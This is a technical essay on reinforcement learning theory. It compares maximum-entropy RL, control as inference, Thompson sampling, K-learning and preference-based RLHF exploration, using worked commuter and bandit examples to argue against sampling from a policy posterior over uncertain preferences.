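Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer what Pittsburgh taxi drivers care about from the location records of 25 drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. Many distributions over routes match the averages in these records, such as the average miles of interstate and number of left turns. The researchers chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some routes for reasons the averages don't support. When the outcome of each action is certain, this distribution gives every route a probability that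 grows exponentially with its reward.

On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 77.3% for a model that applied softmax to ordinary action values and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. When three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The softmax model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the two routes that share a road get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2.

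This is a good argument for an observer with limited data, but a driver who knows her own preferences doesn't need the least committed description of them. The same limit applies to the main guarantee proved in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). Their distribution minimises a predictor's worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what the agent did.

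Robustness to an adversary can give an agent a reason to randomise. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) shows how an entropy bonus can provide this protection. In a one-step version, the adversary assigns each action a a probability q(a), and the agent receives an extra −log q(a) for the action it takes. The extra reward is small for actions the adversary thought likely. If the adversary knows the agent's probabilities, its best strategy is to copy them, and the agent's average extra reward then equals the entropy of its policy. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the best defence against this adversary. The argument is relevant to someone trying to lose a pursuer, but not to a commuter trying to avoid traffic, because traffic jams do not form in response to one commuter's plans.

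*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) goes in the other direction, starting with any set of possible reward functions and constructing a single reward function whose entropy-regularised solution does best in the worst case over the set. The construction sets the reward to log π*(a|s), where π* is a robust policy, so it requires solving the robust problem first. It also works for any policy, however bad, that gives every action some probability. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that adding an entropy bonus to a given reward makes an agent robust in a useful way.

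Another reason to add the bonus is that it can speed up learning, as Haarnoja and colleagues found with their algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). The agent explores more widely but still gives up on clearly unpromising actions, and it gives equal probability to actions that look equally good. The 2017 paper describes the aim as learning "all of the ways of performing the task". A robot that has learned many ways to move forward can later specialise in running or bounding, and it has more ways to recover from a push.

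All of these advantages help an agent that does not yet know its rewards or dynamics, or whose task may change. When the agent knows both and the task stays the same, the bonus only lowers its expected return, unless variety is valuable in itself. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of economic and machine-learning models of choice, Rawat and Rust (2026) doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies at all. In standard economic models, people care about a policy only for the rewards it brings.

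### Planning by supposing success

Control as inference starts from an invented event. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an "optimality variable" to each step, which is either true or false, and sets the probability that it is true to

exp R(s,a)

The exponential of a step's reward can serve as the probability that the step was optimal only if rewards are zero or negative. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this. The planner then conditions on every step being optimal and uses Bayes' rule to calculate which actions the agent probably took. The resulting probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward.

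If actions have certain outcomes, this gives the same behaviour as entropy regularisation with α = 1. If chance plays a part, the value of an action becomes

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ]

The soft Bellman equation has E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. Control as inference instead exponentiates the value of each possible next state before averaging, which gives the best outcomes far more weight than their probabilities warrant.

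Suppose an agent can have a reward of 6 for sure, or a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble's expected return is 5. Both the policy posterior and entropy-regularised control compare 6 with 5 and take the sure reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Control as inference compares e⁶ ≈ 403 with

½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰ ≈ 11,014

and takes the gamble with probability 11,014/(11,014 + 403) = 0.96. It values the gamble like a sure reward of 9.3. Even if the chance of winning 10 were only 1.8%, it would take the gamble about half the time.

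Subtracting 10 from every reward makes the reason clearer. The sure option is then worth −4, so it counts as optimal with probability e⁻⁴ = 0.018. The gamble counts as optimal with probability 1 if it wins and almost 0 if it loses, which averages to 0.5. Someone who hears that things went optimally should therefore guess that the agent gambled and won. That inference is correct about the past, but an agent that uses it to choose an action acts as if it already knew the outcome would be good.

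Levine describes the same error as the agent assuming it has some control over the dynamics. Conditioning on optimality raises the probability of winning the gamble from 0.5 to 0.99995, so the agent plans as if the coin were loaded in its favour. The commuter would likewise plan as if the bridge were nearly always clear. If jams became so frequent that the river road took 23 minutes on average, two more than the hill road, she would still take the river road on 97% of mornings.

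The size of the error depends on the size of the rewards. In Tolpin's bandit, where the reward is at most 1, if the two actions win with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, control as inference chooses the better action with probability 0.685, and the other two methods choose it with probability 0.690.

Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and adjust only the agent's action probabilities to match the distribution over optimal trajectories as closely as possible. The resulting objective is expected reward plus entropy, which leads back to the soft Bellman equation and to 0.73 for the sure reward. Ziebart and colleagues reached the same equation in 2010 by measuring only the entropy of each action given the information available to the agent when it acts. Their 2008 method assumed that chance has a limited effect on behaviour.

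Tolpin's method needs no such remedy. It averages over chance when it computes J(π), and exponentiates only afterwards.

### Ordinary inference rewards random actions

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. Each can be written as a search for the distribution over trajectories with the best score. The score combines a term for how well the distribution fits the dynamics and rewards with an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs between the calculations.

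Marginal inference, which underlies Levine's first method, gives credit for the entropy of both states and actions. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference gives no credit for entropy and returns a single best trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions, so the agent cannot react to what happens along the way. Planning itself gives credit for the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, but not for the entropy of the action, so the planner gains nothing by acting randomly.

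Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared these kinds of inference on 5,000 small, randomly generated planning problems. When outcomes were highly uncertain, an approximate version of their planning inference chose better next actions than exact versions of the other kinds. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact maximum a posteriori (MAP) and marginal MAP inference did better. In a separate problem, the agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react. The planning method kept reacting and earned a reward of 1, while a method based on marginal MAP made that trade and earned 0.33.

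The optimism remains even with the right entropy term. The framework maximises (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)], where λ is a risk parameter, and this equals ordinary expected return only in the limit as λ goes to zero. At λ = 1, planning inference always chooses the gamble over the sure 6. It switches to the sure reward once λ drops below about 0.08.

Two later papers restate the result for active inference, a theory that treats both action and perception as inference. Ordinary approximate inference minimises free energy. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning adds an entropy correction to it. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) gives this correction as the entropy of each action given the state before it. Because the planner minimises the total, adding this entropy cancels the bonus that ordinary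 inference gives to random actions. Once the dynamics are fixed, this is exactly the bonus that entropy-regularised control keeps.

These distributions are all over states and actions, whereas Tolpin's is over policies. Choosing one kind of trajectory inference over another therefore does not determine whether an agent should sample from Tolpin's distribution.

### Returning to the same choice

Tolpin's second example shows how the policy posterior differs from entropy-regularised control. The agent has one decision state, where it can *take* a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or *pass*, which gives no reward. After a pass, the agent returns to the same state with probability ρ; otherwise the episode ends.

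The two deterministic policies are always taking, which has an expected return of 1, and always passing, which has an expected return of 0 however often the agent comes back. The policy posterior therefore gives "take" a probability of e/(1 + e) = 0.73 for every ρ.

Under entropy regularisation with α = 1, let V be the soft value of the decision state. Taking is worth 1, and passing is worth ρV, because the agent gets another turn with probability ρ. The soft Bellman equation is

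V = log( exp(ρV) + e )

With x = exp V, this becomes

x = x^ρ + e

and the probability of taking is e/x. For ρ = 1/2, write y for the square root of x. Then y² − y − e = 0, which gives y = 2.22 and x = 4.94. The agent takes the reward with probability 2.72/4.94 = 0.55.

| ρ | Chance of taking per visit, policy posterior | Chance of taking per visit, entropy-regularised | Episodes in which the entropy-regularised agent gets the reward |
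|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 81% |

At ρ = 0.99 the entropy-regularised agent passes on almost every visit, but it still collects the reward in most episodes, after about 20 visits on average. It keeps passing because each visit earns another entropy bonus. At ρ = 1/2 the decision state has a soft value of 1.60, although the agent can collect at most 1 in reward.

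Tolpin attributes the difference to commitment. A deterministic policy that passes once will pass on every visit, while a stochastic policy chooses again each time. This explains how the two methods calculate values, but not how Tolpin's agent behaves. An agent that samples from p* at every decision also chooses again on each visit, using probabilities derived from deterministic policies.

### Fresh moods and lasting ones

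Random utility explains where the two calculations differ. The policy posterior follows if each policy gets one Gumbel draw for the whole episode. In 1987 the economist John Rust extended McFadden's model from single choices to sequences of choices by drawing new noise at every decision.

As Rawat and Rust present this *dynamic discrete choice* model, a person in state s sees a shock ε(a) for each available action. The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and they follow a Gumbel distribution shifted to have mean zero. The person takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), knowing that later decisions will bring new shocks. The choice looks random only to an observer who cannot see the shocks.

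The value of a state, before the person sees the shocks, is the expected maximum of Q(s,a) + ε(a). The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is itself a Gumbel variable, so with shocks of standard scale this expected maximum is

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

This is the soft Bellman equation with α = 1. The choice probabilities are also the same, by the calculation that gave the policy posterior, with actions in place of policies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the two models lead to the same values, policy and distribution of observed behaviour. No amount of data on states and actions can therefore distinguish an agent that values entropy from one that acts on momentary changes in its preferences.

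In Rust's model, the entropy term is the average shock of the chosen action. When an action with probability π(a|s) is chosen, its shock is −log π(a|s) on average, since an unlikely action needs a large shock to be chosen. The hill road's shock is worth an average of 1.31 minutes to the commuter on mornings when she takes that road, and the river road's shock is worth 0.31 minutes on mornings when she takes that one. Weighted by how often she takes each road, the average is 0.58 minutes, which is the entropy of her choice.

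In Tolpin's second example, passing may bring the agent back to the same choice. Under Rust's assumptions, the agent would then have newly drawn preferences, and the chance to act on them is valuable. If preferences are drawn only once for each policy, returning brings nothing new, so ρ has no effect.

The zero mean of the shocks matters in this example because the episode can end. Standard Gumbel shocks have a mean of 0.58, so each extra visit would add to the expected reward, and at ρ = 1/2 the probability of taking would fall from 0.55 to 0.45. In the lecture note's setting, which never ends, a different mean shifts all values equally and leaves the policy unchanged.

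Neither kind of noise is a natural model of most tastes. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that shocks are independent over time restrictive and say it is made to simplify computation. Someone who dislikes steep roads today will probably dislike them tomorrow. Tolpin's noise lasts, but each policy's draw counts only once. A lasting dislike of passing would count on every pass, and ρ would then matter.

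In Rust's model, the agent also sees the shocks before choosing, which a randomising planner cannot do. Seeing her moods first gains the commuter 0.58 minutes' worth of value. If a program picks her road with the same probabilities but cannot see her moods, the shocks average out to zero, and she is left with a trip that is 0.27 minutes longer.

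## Randomness as a way to learn about the world

An agent that already knows its rewards and dynamics lowers its expected return whenever it samples a worse action. If it doesn't know them, the outcome of an unusual action may help it choose better later. If learning is the reason to sample from a posterior, then sampling is worthwhile only when acting gives the agent information it can still use.

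The commuter who has just moved to town thinks the bridge is clear on either three mornings in four or one in four. If she detours whenever there is a jam, the river road averages 20.75 minutes under the first hypothesis and 28.25 under the second. The hill road takes 21 minutes either way, and she learns nothing about the bridge when she takes that road.

### Drawing a model of the world

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse Strens's (2000) extension of Thompson sampling to problems with many steps. The agent starts with a prior over complete models of the world, each of which specifies all the rewards and transition probabilities. Before every episode, it draws one model from its current posterior and computes the optimal policy for that model. It follows this policy until the episode ends, because drawing a new model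 at every step worked less well in tests by Russo and colleagues. It then updates the posterior with everything it observed.

On her first morning, the commuter is equally likely to draw the mostly clear bridge or the mostly jammed one. If she draws the mostly clear bridge, she takes the river road. Finding the bridge clear raises the probability that she takes the river road the next morning to 3/4, and finding it jammed lowers the probability to 1/4. If she draws the mostly jammed bridge, she takes the hill road, and the odds stay even for the next day. Her choice stops being random as she gathers evidence.

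The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total reward an agent misses compared with one that followed the best policy from the start. For a world with S states, A actions and episodes of τ steps, Osband and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T steps is at most a constant times

τS √(AT log(SAT))

If we ignore the logarithm, this bound only doubles when the number of steps quadruples, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The bound holds for any prior, but it applies to the loss averaged over worlds drawn from that prior. An agent whose prior rules out the true world has no such guarantee.

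The proof relies on the fact that, given the agent's data, the true model and the sampled model have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable return is the same on average in both. The expected regret therefore equals the average gap between the return the agent predicts from its sampled model and the return it actually gets. This gap depends only on errors about the states and actions the agent visits, which are also the ones it collects new data on.

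Thompson sampling can produce poor draws even when the bound holds, because it chooses each option with the probability that it is best, without accounting for how much better it is. The river road could make the commuter's trip a quarter of a minute shorter or more than seven minutes longer, but she tries it on her first morning with probability 1/2. If she is staying for only a week, even full knowledge of the bridge would save her at most 1.25 minutes over five trips, so she should take the hill road every day.

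### Ignoring what the agent does not know

Control as inference also produces action probabilities described as posteriors. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that these probabilities guide exploration poorly because they leave out the agent's uncertainty about its environment. They illustrate this with a small bandit problem.

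The agent chooses one of N actions in each round. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially assigns each case a probability of 1/2. The other N − 2 actions give 0.999. The agent therefore needs to try action 2 only once to learn which action is best.

The best plan is to try action 2 immediately. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing action 2, gains 1 per round over action 1, and has no regret. If the reward is −2, the agent loses 3 compared with action 1 and never chooses action 2 again. The average regret is 1.5, and the trial is worthwhile if more than three rounds remain.

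A Thompson sampler tries action 2 with probability 1/2 in each round until it has tried it once. In the good case it waits one round on average and so loses 1, and in the bad case it loses 3. Its average regret is 2. In a final round, when information is useless, the same random choice loses 0.5 on average.

The best learner in this problem chooses its actions deterministically, by planning ahead to what it will learn. This requires considering every sequence of future actions and observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so exact planning is feasible only in very small problems. Thompson sampling is a substitute that takes less computation. The learning account therefore justifies randomness as a practical approximation, even when there is something to learn.

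Soft Q-learning, which is based on the soft Bellman equation, does much worse. It applies softmax to the estimated average rewards, with inverse temperature β = 1/α. The average reward of action 2 is 0, so the method treats it like an action known to give a reward of 0. With β = 1 and N = 100, the agent needs about 270 rounds on average to try action 2 once, and a larger β increases that number. Even if β is close to zero and the agent chooses almost uniformly, it needs about N rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to N.

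*K-learning*, which O'Donoghue proposed in 2018, corrects this by exponentiating the possible values of an action before averaging over the agent's beliefs:

P(a) ∝ E[ exp(βQ(a)) ]

Here Q(a) is the unknown value of action a, and the expectation is over the agent's posterior. For action 2, the right-hand side is (e^(2β) + e^(−2β))/2. At β = 1 this is 3.76, compared with 2.72 for action 1. The table gives the chance that the agent tries action 2 in the first round with N = 10.

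| β | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.89 |

O'Donoghue and colleagues report a regret of at most 2.2 for K-learning in this problem, however many other actions there are.

K-learning uses the same kind of average that made control as inference overvalue a gamble between 10 and nothing. Optimism was a mistake there because chance decided the outcome afresh each time, so the agent could do nothing to repeat a win. The payoff of action 2, however, is unknown but fixed, so optimism encourages a useful trial. If the action is good, the agent can collect its payoff in every later round, and if it is bad, the agent takes the loss only once.

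In problems with many steps, K-learning adds a bonus of σ²β/(2n) to the estimated reward of each action in each state, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action there and σ is a constant. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. K-learning's regret bound matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the methods on DeepSea, an N × N grid where the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by moving right at every step. An agent that picks directions at random with equal probability succeeds once in 2^N episodes, or about once in a million for N = 20. Learning time grew slowly with grid size for Thompson sampling and K-learning, while soft Q-learning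 failed on large grids. Neural-network versions of the three methods gave similar results. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that methods like soft Q-learning can do very well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

### Actions that belong to the best plan

In a problem with many steps, an agent can have the correct probability that each action is best and still explore badly. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows this with a chain of states. In each state the agent can leave, for a reward of zero, or continue, for a slightly negative reward. The final state gives a reward of 1 or −1, and the agent initially assigns both the same probability.

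Continuing is the best action in every state if the final reward is 1, and leaving is best if it is −1, so each action has a probability of 1/2 of being best. An agent that samples from these probabilities at every step will probably leave early. With ten choices on the way, it needs 1,024 episodes on average to reach the end. Continuing a few times and then leaving is not optimal under either reward.

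Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore define optimality for a state and an action together. A pair (s, a) is optimal at step l if the agent reaches s at that step by taking only optimal actions, and a is the optimal action there. The posterior probability of this event accounts for both the agent's uncertainty and the randomness of the transitions. In each state, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to the posterior probability of the pair. In the chain, it continues from the first state with probability 1/2. After that it always continues, because reaching the later states is optimal only if the final reward is 1. It needs two episodes on average to reach the end.

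The marginal action rule in Tolpin's method resembles the version that fails in the chain, because it includes policies that would never have reached the current state, such as the hill policies when the commuter is at the jam.

The joint probabilities are usually too hard to compute. Thompson sampling gets them right on average, since a pair's probability equals the expected frequency with which a Thompson sampler visits it. Tarbouriech and colleagues' method, VAPOR, instead approximates them by solving one optimisation problem. With known dynamics, it looks for the visit frequencies λ(s,a) that maximise

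Σ λ(s,a) [ E r(s,a) + σ(s,a) √(−2 log λ(s,a)) ]

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions, E r is the estimated reward and σ measures the agent's uncertainty about it. The frequencies have to be ones that some policy can produce. The second term comes from an upper limit on how much higher the agent's estimate of a reward could be if it learned that the pair was part of the optimal plan. The limit is higher for rewards the agent knows little about and for pairs that are unlikely to be optimal.

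In the bandit with one unknown action, σ is 2 for action 2 and 0 for the rest. The maximum is then reached by choosing action 2 with probability 0.44, however large N is, while the true probability that action 2 is best is 0.5. After the agent tries action 2 once, σ is 0 for that action too, and the agent always chooses the best action.

The formula is equivalent to adding an optimistic bonus and an entropy bonus, with a separate temperature for each state and action. The temperatures fall to zero as the agent's uncertainty disappears.

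If the dynamics are also unknown, VAPOR plans with the average transition probabilities and increases σ to compensate. Tarbouriech and colleagues also built a simplified version for neural networks and tested it on 57 Atari games. It needed about half as many frames of play as an otherwise identical agent with no entropy bonus to reach that agent's peak score, and about two thirds as many as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

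In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025), the agent holds beliefs directly about the value of each action under optimal behaviour. By Bellman's equation, an observed reward must equal the value of the action taken minus the expected value of the best action in the next state. Each observation therefore rules out some combinations of values.

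In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is or move to a goal, and either action gives a reward of −1. Suppose it has only tried staying. Staying gave it a reward of −1 and left it with the same choice, so moving must be better than staying by exactly 1. The agent can infer this without having tried moving or knowing the value of either action.

Guo and colleagues use such beliefs to define the probability that a deterministic policy is optimal given the data. This is the total probability of the value functions under which the policy picks the best action in every state. The agent can select each policy with this probability, without computing it, by drawing one value function and taking the actions that are best under it. In a bandit, this procedure is ordinary Thompson sampling.

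### Sampling when there is nothing to learn

Guo and colleagues' distribution and the policy posterior both assign probabilities to deterministic policies, but the probabilities mean different things. A commuter who knows how often the bridge jams also knows that "river, and detour if there is a jam" has the highest expected return, so the probability that this policy is optimal is 1. The policy posterior assigns it 0.534, regardless of what she observes.

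Tolpin estimates returns from random simulated episodes, so the planner may learn something while it computes. But the dynamics are fixed, and the agent's own actions never update the distribution it is approximating. If the commuter samples from p*, her trips are about 0.7 minutes longer than necessary, which adds up to almost three hours over 250 working days. Her average regret per trip stays the same however many trips she takes, whereas a learner's shrinks.

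Tolpin's sampling is thus not exploration, and it would work poorly as exploration. In the bandit with one unknown action, the policy posterior computed from average rewards gives the same probabilities as soft Q-learning with β = 1, so with N = 10 an agent sampling from it tries action 2 about 4% of the time.

Tolpin can reply that the method was never meant for exploration. The August revision states that the method takes the environment model as fixed and uses the distribution over policies to represent uncertainty about the agent's preferences. On that view, the commuter's extra minutes are a loss only if the stated rewards are exactly what she wants. This answers the charge that the method explores badly, but it also means that the regret bounds for Thompson sampling don't support Tolpin's agent, because they depend on the agent learning from its actions.

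### Learning what someone wants

Uncertainty about preferences can also be ordinary ignorance. Suppose an assistant is planning breakfast for Bob, who likes either eggs or porridge better, and the assistant doesn't know which. Trying things out can then be useful for the same reason as driving to the bridge. In a *duelling bandit*, the agent offers two options at a time and sees only which one the person picks. The standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that someone prefers option 1 to option 2 as

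1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Under Luce's rule for two options, Bob picks eggs with probability 0.88 if their reward is 2 higher than the reward for porridge, and 0.12 if it is 2 lower. If the assistant thinks these two cases are equally likely, a single choice of eggs raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.88. If the assistant is only unsure whether eggs are better by 2 or by 3, the same choice raises the probability of the larger gap from 0.5 to just 0.52.

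A duelling version of Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from the posterior, offers the best option under each, and asks which is better. While the agent is very uncertain, the two options often differ, and the answer is informative. As the posterior narrows, the two options are more often the same, and the agent has less to learn by asking.

The assistant can resolve its uncertainty about Bob's rewards by asking questions, but this doesn't make his choices any less random. If he picks eggs 60% of the time, the assistant will eventually learn that the gap in rewards is 0.41. The policy posterior will still give eggs a probability of 0.6, even though the assistant has nothing left to learn.

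In longer tasks, a person can compare whole episodes. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that samples both rewards and dynamics, and proves that the samples converge to the true ones. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, start from existing comparisons and account for the rater's reliability. Their agent then draws two models, runs the best policy for each, asks the rater which run was better and updates its beliefs. After its last question, the agent stops sampling and returns the policy that is optimal for its most probable model. The bound on that policy's expected shortfall decreases with the square root of the number of comparisons.

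The same idea can reduce the number of human judgments needed to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that score well. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a form of duelling Thompson sampling to choose which answers to compare.

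They worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used a Gaussian distribution to represent uncertainty in the reward model's last layer. For each prompt, their method sampled a score for every candidate answer and took the one with the highest score. It then chose a rival answer based on both the rival's strength and the reward model's uncertainty about the outcome of the comparison. The baseline picked two answers at random. Another model, PairRM, stood in for human raters.

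After 1,400 comparisons, the researchers tested how often each reward model predicted PairRM's preference on 500 new prompts. Average accuracy over three runs was 0.597 with equal weight on the two criteria and 0.561 for the baseline, a difference of about 18 prompts. The other four weightings also beat the baseline, with accuracies from 0.577 to 0.596. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 0.635 and the baseline 0.549, but both of these results come from single runs.

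This is modest evidence that choosing the questions helps. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the baseline did slightly worse with more data, which suggests a lot of noise. Every version of the new method drew its first answer by Thompson sampling, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the draw from the effect of choosing a good rival answer. Cercola and colleagues tested only the reward model and didn't check whether the language model's answers improved.

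Thompson sampling favours options that are probably good, which is valuable if Bob has to eat whatever the assistant tries. A paid rater loses little by reading a bad answer, so the agent can ask the most useful question. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) direct questions at the uncertain reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps random exploration but updates less often, so raters can answer many questions in parallel.

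*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose questions without a Thompson draw. In the experiment, run at Google DeepMind, a language model with nine billion parameters wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. A set of 100 reward predictors estimated the rater's choice for every pair of answers, and the algorithm selected the pair on which the estimates varied most for the rater to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting model did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000.

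A larger language model simulated the raters, and part of the gain came from updating the model being trained continuously as answers arrived. The researchers extrapolated to a million comparisons to get their figure of a thousandfold gain. While they gathered comparisons, the model being trained picked each next word or word fragment at random from the five most likely. For the final evaluation, Asghari and colleagues turned this randomness off, so the model always picked the most likely one.

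## The case against randomising over uncertain preferences

Under standard decision theory, an agent that is unsure what it wants and cannot find out more should average its possible reward functions and follow a policy that is best for that average, without sampling.

### Averaging the rewards

Suppose the commuter doesn't know how much she enjoys the view from the hill road. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth nothing to her and a 40% chance that it is worth four minutes of driving. The river road, with the detour, is worth −20 either way. The hill road is worth −21 if the view is worth nothing and −17 if it is worth four minutes, so its expected value is −19.4. She should therefore take the hill road every day, even though she probably prefers the river road. She would lose one minute in the first case but gain three in the second, which is enough to make up for the lower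 probability.

If she instead draws one of the two hypotheses each morning and takes the road that is best under it, she takes the river road 60% of the time. Her average is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−19.4) = −19.76. Any other mixture also gives a weighted average of −20 and −19.4, so none can beat −19.4.

The same reasoning works for problems with many steps. Let d_π(s,a,s′) be the expected number of times per episode that an agent following π takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. These numbers depend on the policy and the dynamics, but not on the rewards. The expected return under a reward function R is

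J_R(π) = Σ d_π(s,a,s′) R(s,a,s′)

which is linear in R. If the agent averages this over its beliefs about R, the numbers d_π stay the same and each reward turns into its mean:

E[ J_R(π) ] = J_R̄(π)

where R̄ is the mean reward function. The agent thus faces an ordinary planning problem with rewards R̄, where randomising can tie with the best deterministic policy but never beat it.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this result for a program that observes an expert, infers a posterior over the expert's rewards and then acts. The aim is to lose as little as possible compared with the policy that is optimal for the true rewards. The program's actions don't change that policy's return, so minimising the expected loss means maximising the expected return. The theorem is stated for every p-norm of the losses across starting states, which is too broad.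 The linear argument works for the plain sum of losses and for problems with one initial state, like Tolpin's, but a measure that squares the losses before adding them can favour a different policy.

The program in this work models the expert as choosing actions by a softmax rule, but it uses that rule only to interpret the expert's behaviour. The program itself follows the policy that is optimal for the mean reward.

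Later work on learning rewards relies on the same theorem. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a set of possible environments. If the best policy in each has no expected regret, planning with the mean reward is optimal in all of them, whichever candidate reward function is true. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The training minimises squared error, so with enough data the network's prediction approaches the mean reward given the behaviour. They prove that the method then infers rewards and chooses a policy as well as any Bayesian could.

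The argument needs a common scale for the different hypotheses. For the commuter, that scale is minutes of driving. If she were torn between punctuality and beauty and had no exchange rate between them, she would have no mean to maximise. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe the philosopher Isaac Levi's procedure for such cases. The agent considers every weighted combination of its values. This may leave several acts admissible, and the agent uses further values to choose among them. If more than one act still remains, the agent could pick at random, but the procedure gives no reason to prefer this to any other way of picking.

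### The same argument applied to the policy posterior

Random utility reproduces Tolpin's distribution only by giving each whole policy its own noise term, so the distribution isn't quite a belief about reward functions, but the same averaging argument applies. Suppose the utility of policy π is J(π) + G_π, where G_π is standard Gumbel noise that the agent can't observe. The expected utility of each policy is then about J(π) + 0.58. Adding the same constant to every policy doesn't change their ranking, so the policy with the highest expected return is still the best choice, and an agent that accepts Tolpin's whole account of where the uncertainty comes from still has no reason to sample.

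Tolpin describes the sampled behaviour as "optimal under preference uncertainty" and says it retains information that is lost when the agent follows only the most probable policy. But the agent doesn't need to act randomly to keep that information, because it can store the full distribution while following the best policy. It can then use what it knows about how close the alternatives are when someone offers to clarify its preferences, or when the available options change.

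Sampling a hypothesis about one's own preferences and acting on it is probability matching. In the guessing game with the red and green light, matching lowers accuracy from 60% to 52%. If the more common colour appears with probability p, matching lowers accuracy by (2p − 1)(1 − p). The largest loss is 12.5 percentage points, at p = 3/4.

### The price of a draw

How much does sampling cost? With two policies whose returns differ by Δ, the policy posterior gives the worse one a probability of 1/(1 + e^Δ). The expected loss is therefore

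Δ/(1 + e^Δ)

| Gap Δ | Chance of the worse policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.19 |
| 1.28 | 0.218 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

Mistakes become rarer as the gap Δ between the two policies grows, but each one loses more. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives (Δ − 1)e^Δ = 1, so the expected loss is greatest at a gap of about 1.28, where it equals Δ − 1, or about 0.28. A commuter who counts each minute as one unit therefore loses at most about 17 seconds per trip, on average, by sampling between two policies.

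The loss can grow when there are more policies, because many poor ones can together outweigh the best one. The entropy of the policy posterior, H(P), limits the damage. With equal counting, log P(π) = J(π) − log Z, and therefore

H(P) = −Σ P(π) log P(π) = log Z − Σ P(π) J(π)

Z is a sum of positive terms, one of which is exp J(π*) for the best policy π*, so log Z is at least J(π*). Substituting this gives

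J(π*) − Σ P(π) J(π) ≤ H(P) ≤ |S| log|A|

The left-hand side is the expected loss from following a policy drawn from the posterior. The last step holds because an agent with |A| actions in each of |S| states has |A|^|S| policies, and entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of policies.

For the commuter's four policies, the expected loss is 0.54 minutes, the entropy is 1.16 and the upper limit is 2 log 2 = 1.39. For the river road with ten junctions, which has 2,048 policies, the loss is 1.01 minutes, the entropy is 6.95 and the limit is 7.62. This limit is loose, because no set of 2,048 returns could produce a loss above about 5.0, which occurs if every other policy trails the best one by about 6.0. Even so, the possible loss increases with the size of the problem. An agent with four actions in each of 16 states has a limit of 22 units, which is no useful guarantee if the most it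 can earn is 5.

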